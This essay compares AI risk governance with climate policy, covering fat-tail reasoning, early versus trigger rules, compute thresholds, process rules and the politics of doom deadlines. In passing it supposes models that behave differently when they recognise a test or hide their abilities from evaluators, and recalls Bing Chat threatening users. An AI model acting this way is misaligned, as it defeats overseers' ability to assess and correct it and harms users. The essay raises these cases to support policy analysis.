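*Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Weitzman, 2013), on which Raimi later drew, explains when unlikely disasters dominate the calculation. A distribution has a fat tail if probability falls only slowly as outcomes get worse. In a simple version of Weitzman's model, with *η* equal to 2, a disaster's weight is its probability divided by the share of consumption that survives it. A 1 percent chance of losing 90 percent of consumption then has a weight of 0.1. A 0.2 percent chance of losing 99 percent has a weight of 0.2, so the rarer disaster matters twice as much. If probabilities keep falling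 this slowly, the model implies that society should pay an infinite amount to avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide. Weitzman called this result absurd and took it only as a warning not to ignore extreme outcomes.

Raimi argues in Resources that work on AI must begin immediately, but that claim needs more support than Weitzman's reasoning provides. His reasoning shows that governments should consider unlikely AI catastrophes, but not that the chance of one is high enough to decide policy. Precautions can also have very bad outcomes. Weitzman raised this worry about cooling the planet artificially, and Amodei fears that a pause could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. A small chance of ruin is a reason to take precautions, but people still have to work out which policy would protect against it.

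For climate, Weitzman recommended steadily increasing emissions cuts, looking for early signs of catastrophe, preparing an emergency plan and deciding in ten or twenty years whether to do much more. The same approach to AI would need a far shorter timetable. Even at METR's long-run rate, AI time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete, grow a thousandfold in about six years.

### When early rules are worth their cost

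Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Waiting has option value because a country cannot recover the money that companies spend obeying a bad rule. But preventing irreversible harm also has option value, because such harm closes off choices. Saphores and Carr studied this conflict for a pollutant that builds up over time. When uncertainty was small, neither consideration clearly outweighed the other. When it was large enough, cutting emissions immediately was the better choice in their model, so uncertainty is not always a reason to wait.

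Whether a country should wait depends partly on how likely a disaster is in the meantime. Suppose that waiting two years saves the country 5 units because it can then write better rules. But with probability *p*, a disaster in those two years does 100 units of damage that early rules could have averted.

| Share of the damage that early rules avert | Expected loss from waiting | Early rules are better if *p* is above |
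|---|---|---|
| All | 100*p* | 5% |
| Half | 50*p* | 10% |
| A quarter | 25*p* | 20% |

The required probabilities fall to a tenth of these if the disaster would do 1,000 units of damage. They fall to a fifth if legislators can easily revise the early rules, so that waiting saves only 1 unit.

The probability *p* covers only disasters that happen during the wait. If someone sees a 10 percent chance of catastrophe this century but thinks only a tenth of that risk falls in the next two years, their *p* is 1 percent. Even short AI timelines may not be enough to justify acting early. If *p* is 5 percent, as in the earlier illustration for short timelines, early rules are no better than waiting even if they work perfectly, and worse if they avert only a quarter of the damage. The case for acting early therefore depends as much on how well early rules work and how large the disaster would be as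 on when AI arrives.

### Gradual and sudden losses

The harm from delaying carbon cuts builds up gradually. Each year of delay adds about 0.02°C of warming, and a government that regrets the delay can make up for part of it with faster cuts. Some AI losses could instead come all at once. A danger that does 1 unit of damage every year is as harmful on average as one with a 1 percent chance each year of doing 100 units. After five years, a government facing the first danger has seen 5 units of damage, but a government facing the second has a 95 percent chance of having seen none, in which case it has learned very little.

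*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine missions before it exploded in 1986. That record made engineers less attentive to warnings. Even if each launch had a 10 percent chance of disaster, there would have been a 39 percent chance of nine successes in a row.

AI's abilities can also improve suddenly. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare this to water freezing when it reaches a certain temperature. OpenAI's o3 model solved over 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, when earlier models had managed 2 percent. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to resist AI for several years. The jump may partly reflect the test, because scores on such hard problems rise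 little until a model is nearly good enough to solve them. Models could likewise show little progress towards being able to carry out a difficult crime until they are nearly capable of it.

Kolt and colleagues add that the case for a strict measure can weaken with time. Closing a border may stop an epidemic in its first week but do little once the disease has spread, even though officials know much more by then. Nordhaus's ramp is based on the opposite assumption, that strict cuts become more worthwhile later. Rules on publishing a dangerous model's weights are like closing the border, since they cannot recall copies people already have. Rules against bias in hiring software are more like the ramp, because employers can replace a biased program.

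The evidence that AI harm will come suddenly is still mostly theoretical. The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 increased over several months, which gave the authorities time to notice and warn people.

### Rules that technology overtakes

Critics of early rules can point to the thresholds that determine which models several laws cover. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and New York's law covers models above 10²⁶. Developers can estimate the number of operations before training begins, and regulators can apply the thresholds without testing the model.

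But the number is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements increasingly come from work done after initial training and from letting models use more computing power as they answer. Developers also learn to train models more efficiently. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, below both thresholds. Legislators could lower the thresholds, but the rules would then also cover many harmless models.

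Markets would not avoid this problem. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes tradable permits for computing power, with random audits and escalating penalties, partly because detailed rules go out of date. But a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it, while the same amount of computing power can train a model to forecast the weather or to hack into banks.

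Casper and colleagues accept that computing power is a poor measure of danger but defend compute thresholds for some purposes. A mistake means only some needless paperwork if companies that cross a threshold just have to register their models, but it could keep a useful product off the market if crossing the threshold triggers a ban. They add that thresholds may be the only workable option until governments can test models well themselves. This is a good defence of registration, but a weak one of strict limits that depend on training compute alone.

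Other legal categories also become outdated. Route Fifty criticises the EU's AI Act and similar efforts for focusing on a system's intended use, because people in online communities share and remix models for purposes the developers did not intend.

These failures are a better argument for rules that are easy to update than for waiting. A fixed threshold written in 2028 could go out of date just as fast as one written in 2023. Waiting helps only if AI development slows down or people come to understand it better.

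### The missing remedy

Critics can also object that governments don't know what fast AI rules should require. Climate policy has known remedies, such as replacing coal plants with solar panels, and a country can measure how much its emissions fall. But no one has a proven way to ensure that AI far more capable than people does what people intend, so companies wouldn't know how to obey a law that required it. Developers still don't understand well how today's models work internally, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that current techniques do not make AI reliable enough for many high-stakes uses.

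In the numerical example, early rules avert less of the damage when there is no remedy. If they avert a quarter of it instead of all of it, the probability needed to justify acting early rises from 5 to 20 percent. But waiting saves the 5 units only if someone learns something useful in the meantime. If researchers are no closer to a remedy in two years, the country will have taken the risk of waiting and gained nothing from it.

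Climate policy also began without cheap remedies. When the Charney report appeared in 1979, solar power was far too expensive to run an economy, but governments could still tax fuel, require more efficient cars and pay for research. They can take partial measures on AI too. Companies can guard a model's weights, report accidents or stop training more capable models without first solving alignment, although a long halt could cost far more than the 5 units in the example.

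The objection is therefore strong against a law that demands proof of alignment, but weak against rules on security and reporting. It also shows a lasting difference from climate, because an inspector can check whether a power station emits less than last year, but would find it much harder to check whether a model is aligned if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

### Rules that produce evidence

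Several prominent people have asked for stronger evidence before governments regulate AI. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict AI bill in 2024, he said the state's approach must rest on science and empirical evidence. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that governments should have strong evidence before making major policy commitments.

Casper and colleagues reply that this demand suits only some rules. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the package is a process rule. Poor understanding of the risks can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they help governments understand those risks.

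Without such rules, much of the evidence may never reach the public. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, in case the documents turn up in court.

Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would help, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had adopted nine of the 15 in full and the United States only one, a government institute that studies AI safety. State laws in California, New York and Illinois have since added several.

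Process rules have a further advantage in the numerical example. Suppose a reporting duty imposes a burden of half a unit and makes later rules 1 unit better. The duty is then worth having even if *p* is zero, so people can support it without agreeing on any forecast.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries' efforts to delay regulation. The comparison is a fair warning, since AI companies have similar motives, but an argument that was wrong about tobacco could still be right about AI. Scientists already had strong evidence in 1965 that smoking was harmful, while nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause extinction.

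Reports also achieve little if nobody acts on them, as climate policy has shown. And companies can leave out what matters most, as Anthropic did in the public version of METR's study. Casper and colleagues would therefore let companies redact what they publish but give regulators the full documents.

### Trigger rules and emergency powers

Trigger rules let a country wait for a danger sign before committing to strict measures. In a follow-up comment on the 2026 article, Schwab argues that the Montreal Protocol worked because scientists gave policymakers specific, measurable indicators. For AI, Schwab wants governments to legally require developers to pass certain capability benchmarks before releasing a model, but concedes that rapid development makes such benchmarks hard to set.

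One difficulty is leaving enough time to respond. If companies need *L* months to install safeguards and an ability doubles every *D* months, the trigger has to be lower than the dangerous level by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*)

With a year to prepare and a doubling time of four months, this factor is eight. If models became dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, the trigger would have to be 20 hours. But METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so a regulator couldn't have known whether that model had reached the trigger. A cautious regulator would set the trigger lower and accept some false alarms. People who expect slow progress might then object that the compromise had become an early rule.

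Weitzman listed several reasons why waiting for signs of a climate catastrophe might be worth very little. People might be unable to detect the signs, detection might be too expensive or come too late, or they might be unable to respond. All of these reasons also apply to AI triggers. For example, a model might hide its abilities, or a thief might copy it before the developer finishes testing.

Governments can at least make sure they have the legal power to respond. In April 2026, a university student who had interviewed AI safety researchers argued in The Progressive that the United States was unprepared for an AI crisis. The student wrote that companies have to report critical safety incidents to California, but that no government body can do anything about them. The student called for legal authority, written in advance, to shut down a dangerous AI system as soon as a crisis begins. Three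 months later, members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would create such a power.

Drafting a law in advance is not enough, because legislators may never pass it. Raimi notes in Resources that many good climate policies have been written but never enacted. Once in force, an emergency power does little harm until someone uses it, but officials could misuse it against a company they dislike. Congress could reduce that risk by making each order expire after a few days unless a judge extends it.

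Lawmakers can also write rules that regulators can revise as they learn, an approach known as adaptive regulation. Kolt and colleagues recommend it for AI but find that prominent AI rules do not specify what information would lead to a change. For example, the EU can alter parts of its AI Act without passing a new law, but it is unclear what it would have to learn before adding a use to the high-risk list. Kolt and colleagues think such vagueness may be sensible, because nobody can list every future danger. But it allows regulators to put off a change indefinitely.

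Rules that are easy to change are easy to weaken. President Biden's 2023 order on AI left much to agencies' judgement, and his successor revoked it in January 2025. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. Route Fifty recommends climate governance as a model for managing uncertain and changing risks, but concedes that climate governance has yet to show it can meaningfully reduce emissions.

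The Montreal Protocol handled this problem better, because its members could tighten limits on chemicals it already covered without ratifying a new treaty. An AI law could similarly let regulators tighten rules quickly but require a legislative vote to loosen them. This would protect good rules from lobbying, but it would also make a mistaken early rule harder to remove.

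## What declared deadlines do to public debate

Campaigners who say action will be too late after a certain date cannot easily take that date back, whereas a regulator can revise the threshold in a trigger rule. Climate campaigners have used deadlines for decades, so people know more about how deadlines affect climate politics than about how they affect AI politics.

### How 2030 became "twelve years left"

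The IPCC's special report *Global Warming of 1.5 °C* (October 2018) estimated that people had warmed the planet by about 1°C, and that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the same rate. To stay within 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

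The Guardian covered the report under the headline *We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN* (Watts, 2018). Activists soon shortened this to "we have only 12 years". The American politicians Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and John Kerry repeated it, according to *Threshold, budget and deadline* (Asayama, 2021).

Myles Allen, a physicist at Oxford and a lead author of the IPCC report, supported the school strikes for the climate but objected to the slogan. In *Why protesters should be wary of ‘12 years to climate breakdown’ rhetoric* (Allen, 2019), he explained that people took it in two ways, both misleading. Some thought disaster would strike in 2030. But that was only the earliest likely date for reaching 1.5°C, which one can estimate as

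years left = (1.5 − present warming) / (warming per year)

The planet would reach 1.5°C of warming in 12 years if it had already warmed by 1.2°C and was warming by 0.025°C a year. Allen's best estimates were a little over 1°C and a little over 0.02°C a year, which put the date around 2040. Both pairs of figures were within the range of uncertainty. Even if the earlier date was right, Allen wrote, another quarter of a degree would not feel like Armageddon to most of the teenagers on strike, and he wondered what they would think then.

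Emissions had to fall to about half their 2018 level by 2030, so the cuts had to begin at once, but others thought people had 12 years to start acting. The cuts have not clearly begun, and the world will almost certainly miss that benchmark. Allen did not think missing it would make further cuts pointless. He preferred to describe delay as adding to the bill that today's teenagers would have to pay for removing carbon dioxide from the air, by about £8 trillion for each year's emissions.

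A range of 22 years is harder to use in a slogan than a single number. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, reviewed forecasts of climate catastrophe and found that those mentioning uncertainty got less attention online. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other forecasters did. The public is therefore likely to hear the most confident forecasts, even when the scientists were careful.

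### After 2024 passed 1.5°C

In 2017 a group of prominent climate experts warned in *Nature* that the Paris temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions rose or stayed level after 2020, as Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) recounts. One of them was Christiana Figueres, who had led the UN's climate secretariat when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. When 2020 came, Figueres declared that after 2030 "it basically doesn't really matter what humans do", according to Global Policy Journal's *What is the Harm in Forecasting Catastrophe due to Man-Made Global Warming?*. The 2017 warning was defensible because it concerned a particular temperature goal, but the later claim was wrong, since emissions after 2030 will still affect how hot the planet gets.

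The year 2024 was the warmest on record, at about 1.55°C above the level of the late 19th century. In WMO (2025), the World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, described the Paris goal as "not yet dead but in grave danger". Its head, Celeste Saulo, explained that the goal refers to warming over decades, so a single year above 1.5°C did not mean that governments had missed it. She added that every fraction of a degree matters. Two months later, UN Geneva's *Climate change* (2025) reported that the UN secretary-general thought the Paris goals were still within reach, but it also described 1.5°C as a "critical warming threshold" that the world had just passed.

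All of this was consistent with the science, but it confused anyone who had learned that 1.5°C was the limit. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate practitioner, describes how campaigners had to explain that they had not lost, and hastily replaced the threshold with the message about fractions of a degree. It is harder to show that the episode reduced trust in climate scientists or slowed any policy. The biggest setback of the period, the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, followed an election in which climate targets were a minor issue.

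### The case against deadlines, and for them

Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues had predicted such trouble in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), which described how scientists and campaigners gradually turned a political aim into a date. In 1992 governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. They later expressed the danger as a temperature limit, scientists converted that into a carbon budget, and others divided the budget by annual emissions to get the time left. A Canadian university and a German research institute put countdown clocks on their websites.

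Asayama and colleagues thought declaring a deadline could backfire in several ways. Politicians may extend the deadline instead of meeting it. For example, they could let the temperature pass 1.5°C and promise to bring it down later, or reflect sunlight away from the Earth, which would hold temperatures steady without cutting emissions. They may also choose policies that meet the target but are unfair. Talk of an emergency could help someone justify authoritarian rule, and it may put off people who are not already worried. If the date passes and no disaster follows, the public may decide that scientists raised a false alarm.

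This critique consists mostly of predictions, and events since 2019 support only some of them. Politicians do now talk about exceeding 1.5°C of warming and later returning to it. But governments have not taken the emergency powers that critics feared. The British parliament declared a climate emergency in May 2019 through a motion with no legal force. A month later, it used ordinary parliamentary procedure to make net zero by 2050 a legal target.

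Defenders of targets can also cite that law. A government that has promised net zero by 2050 has to explain itself when it approves a new coal mine, and campaigners can take it to court. *Notes from the other existential risk* says the temperature targets focused attention and gave advocates something to hold governments to. *Climate Deadline or No Climate Deadline?* (Dierickx, 2019), a blog post replying to Asayama and colleagues, argues that both climate negotiations and social movements were built around a temperature target and that there is little reason to abandon it.

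Alarm can also move a debate faster than careful statements. One climate researcher disliked the misinformation around Extinction Rebellion, a protest group that blocked roads in London. But he told Physics World that the group had done more for the debate in two weeks than any official discussion he had seen in ten years. The "twelve years" headlines probably helped such movements grow, though they did not start them. Greta Thunberg began her school strike in August 2018, two months before the IPCC report.

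Critics and defenders are partly discussing different things. A target gives a government something to do by a certain date, and the natural response to missing it is to do more. But once a date for doom passes, people have a reason to give up. The IPCC's 2030 benchmark began as a target, and the slogan made it sound like a date for doom.

There is little experimental evidence on whether a closer danger makes people act. Uysal, Martinez and Vestergren (2024), in *The horror of today and the terror of tomorrow*, tried to test this on 222 people in Germany. Half read that climate destruction would arrive within a few years and that "we don't have time". The other half read that it would come later and that there was still time to act. The two groups gave the danger similar ratings, so the experiment could not show the effect of urgency. Most participants were left-leaning students, who may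 already have been too worried for one short article to matter.

### AI forecasts that reach their date

AI researchers have also made many predictions that did not come true on time. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at reading scans within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and Hinton has since said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

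How much credibility a forecaster should lose depends on how confident the forecast was. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the forecaster is right and that the true chance of disaster by the given date is only 1 percent. If the date passes quietly, the listener's confidence in the forecaster should fall from 50 percent to

*q* / (*q* + 0.99)

where *q* is the chance of a quiet outcome if the forecaster was right.

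| Forecast chance of disaster by the date | *q* | Confidence in the forecaster after a quiet outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 34% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 48% |

If a predicted event doesn't happen by its deadline, a forecaster who was nearly certain of it should lose almost all credibility, while one who gave it a 10 percent chance should lose hardly any. This is fair to careful forecasters, but it also means that a year without the event can hardly ever prove them wrong.

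The public will soon be able to check some AI forecasts against their dates. In its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Its best-known scenario, published in 2025, is titled "AI 2027". Amodei's warning of a huge botnet covers the period up to September 2027, but he gave no probability, so if no such botnet has appeared by then, nobody will be able to work out how much that should count against him. If the forecasts fail, many people will probably remember "2027" and forget the odds, just as they forgot the IPCC's range of dates.

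A date may also pass without agreement on what happened. Six teams measured the global temperature for 2024, and all ranked the year as the warmest on record, though not all put it more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. Researchers have no comparable measurement for general AI, and some will call a model general while others point to what it still cannot do. *Notes from the other existential risk* criticizes how much of the discussion is already about when general AI will arrive and how to define it. It favors working out which preparations make sense under any forecast, and welcomes a meeting where the people behind two rival AI scenarios found a good deal to agree on.

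Warnings can also look false because people heeded them. Before 2000, programmers spent years repairing software that might have failed when the century changed because it stored the year as two digits. Little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been a myth. The sceptics had a point, since some countries that had made few repairs also had little trouble, but the repairs surely prevented some failures. If companies slow down in 2027 and no disaster follows, people will have the same argument about AI.

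The fear of crying wolf applies differently to climate change and AI. Asayama and colleagues objected to the image of a cliff partly because most climate damage builds up gradually. Some AI measures, however, stop working suddenly, as when someone publishes a model's weights. A warning tied to such an event can be accurate without naming a year. Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues similarly argued in 2023 that decades could be too long to wait, but gave no date after which it would be too late.

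### "The same people"

In a post on 21 September 2026, President Trump used the failed slogan against AI warnings, writing that the people who had said "We’ll all be dead in twelve years" because of global warming were now saying that AI would kill everyone. Townhall's *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (2026) printed the post in full. A week earlier he had called himself "the Hoax Buster". RedState's *Trump* (2026) concluded that doomsayers on any issue are usually wrong.

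Most of the facts in the post are wrong. The IPCC never predicted that everyone would die by 2030, and 2030 is still more than three years away. The September alarm came mostly from people who build AI, such as Amodei and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, rather than from climate campaigners. Trump also claimed that nobody had died from climate change, but Truthout's *Trump Compares AI Warnings to Past Climate Fears* cites an estimate of 546,000 heat deaths a year over the past decade. That figure includes people who would have died of heat even in a cooler climate, but warming clearly caused some of the deaths.

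The post still shows how a slogan can last longer than the report behind it and give opponents something easy to attack. Trump was already calling climate science a hoax years before 2018, so the post does not show that the slogan turned him against it.

The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?* makes a more thoughtful version of the argument. The columnist grew up hiding under a school desk in nuclear drills, then heard about nuclear winter, then about climate change. "Twenty years ago it was going to wipe us out in 10," the columnist writes of climate change, and ten years later the figure was 20. This history made the columnist sceptical about AI, but the piece ends by accepting that failed predictions are no reason to dismiss this one casually, and that scientists need to be much more specific about what they fear.

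That conclusion is sounder than RedState's. Rode and Fischbeck point out that people can only observe apocalyptic forecasts failing. If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, however great the danger had been. Past alarms are better evidence about disasters that people survive, and there the record is mixed. Scientists were right about the ozone layer and about how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, but the mass famines that some biologists predicted for the 1970s did not happen on the scale they feared. A long series of false alarms is a reason to ask for better evidence, as the columnist does, and to avoid confidently predicting another date.

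Some of the UN's AI experts have asked for a calmer tone. At an event in New York on the day of Trump's post, Joelle Barral, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Barral is an executive at Google DeepMind, which would have to follow any strict rules adopted out of fear. Another member, the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, has no such interest. She complained that people treat AI risk as either the end of everything or nothing to worry about, and turn it into an ideology.

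Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, wants people to separate what scientists know about AI risks from inferences that remain in dispute. He told the same event that the trouble with shouting is that other people can shout just as loudly, The Straits Times reported. He was not asking for less urgency, and he wanted any global discussion to cover both the severity and the uncertainty of the risks. Coxon's warning, which included a date, set off a national argument within days, which Bengio's careful distinctions are unlikely to do, but Trump's posts also reached an enormous audience.

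### Who gains from urgency

Some critics think talk of an AI apocalypse helps the companies that sell AI, because a product that could end the world sounds powerful. Salon calls the warnings an "accountability sink coupled with an investor pitch". If AI itself is the threat, people may forget to blame the executives who released it. Trump, suspicious for another reason, asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

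DuPont came close when it backed limits on CFCs, though it expected to sell the substitutes. The charge would be stronger if alarm reliably made AI companies richer. After Amodei called for a slowdown on Saturday 12 September, anxiety about AI contributed to a fall in stock markets on the Monday, according to Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*. Anthropic's shares rose in November on the day it announced a delay, so investors do not always punish caution. Neither episode shows what the executives intended. Their critics can have interests too. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that Trump has spent millions of dollars on shares in technology companies pursuing AI.

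A company's motives also do not determine whether its warning is true. What it offers to do is a better test. People have good reason to doubt a company that says disaster is near but asks only for rules that it already follows or that shut out smaller rivals. Accepting inspectors who can delay its products would at least put the company at some disadvantage.

Urgency may also weaken democracy. Asayama warns of a "scarcity of politics", in which people focus so much on staying within a physical limit that they stop debating what kind of society they want. Something similar would happen with AI if legislators accepted whatever plan was ready first because experts had told them there was no time to discuss it. Amodei wanted companies to agree on limits before legislators acted, and Congress never voted on the accord that six companies signed with Trump.

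But in the United States officials have used urgency at least as much to avoid AI rules. "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Trump wrote in the same post in which he dismissed the AI warnings. That is also a deadline, with China's victory in place of human extinction. His order of December 2025 used the race with China to justify challenging laws that elected state legislatures had passed. Asayama and colleagues feared that others would use the rhetoric of emergency for purposes its inventors never intended, but in this case the government relied on a separate emergency of its own.

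### Competition for attention

In a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* disputes, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, quoted in Salon, goes further than the editors and thinks the story of a godlike machine is meant to distract people from autonomous weapons, lost jobs and the climate.

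*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested part of this claim. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people in May (half of them British) and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines and short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter. The table compares people who read about existential threats with the control group.

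| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Clear after correcting for many tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause catastrophe | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's ability to cause catastrophe | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's ability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's ability to cause present harms | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
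| Impact of present harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. Participants thought present harms much more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. Only one result fits the distraction theory, a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

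These experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. They did not measure what newspapers print, what foundations fund or what legislators work on, which are the main concerns of critics such as Gebru. The experiments also compared only kinds of AI risk, so they leave open whether attention to AI reduces attention to climate change.

Psychologists' "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that people can only worry so much, so a new fear pushes out an old one. Darrick Evensen and colleagues used the pandemic to test this. They surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. Matthew Sisco and colleagues also found that people who worried more about the virus did not worry less about the climate, but that attention to climate fell as attention to the virus rose. People can apparently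 hold several fears at once, but a new one can still reduce how much they read and talk about the others.

If AI works the same way, it could displace climate change from the news and from legislators' agendas without making people care less about it. Data centres may be an exception because they involve both subjects. In an August Heatmap survey cited by The New Republic, 75 percent of Americans opposed data centres in their communities. Data centres' electricity use is one of the main complaints.

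Polls from 2026 show that fear of an AI catastrophe is widespread but is not what worries people most about AI. Townhall cites a POLITICO poll from September in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and more people favoured pausing the development of advanced models than opposed it. When Anthropic asked people about their concerns, 64 percent named job losses and only 27 percent named AI escaping human control, the least common concern, according to *Notes from the other existential risk*. These results are compatible, because someone can think a catastrophe quite possible and still worry more about losing their job.

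In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when the messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. They argued that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public action. Their findings suggest that campaigners don't need to give a date for the end of the world to get a hearing. Several of the researchers work in advocacy or communications, so they know the problem well but also have a professional interest in better messages. Their paper appeared ten months before Coxon's warning, which did get the public's attention. Whether that attention lasts will be clearer after the new Congress meets in January.
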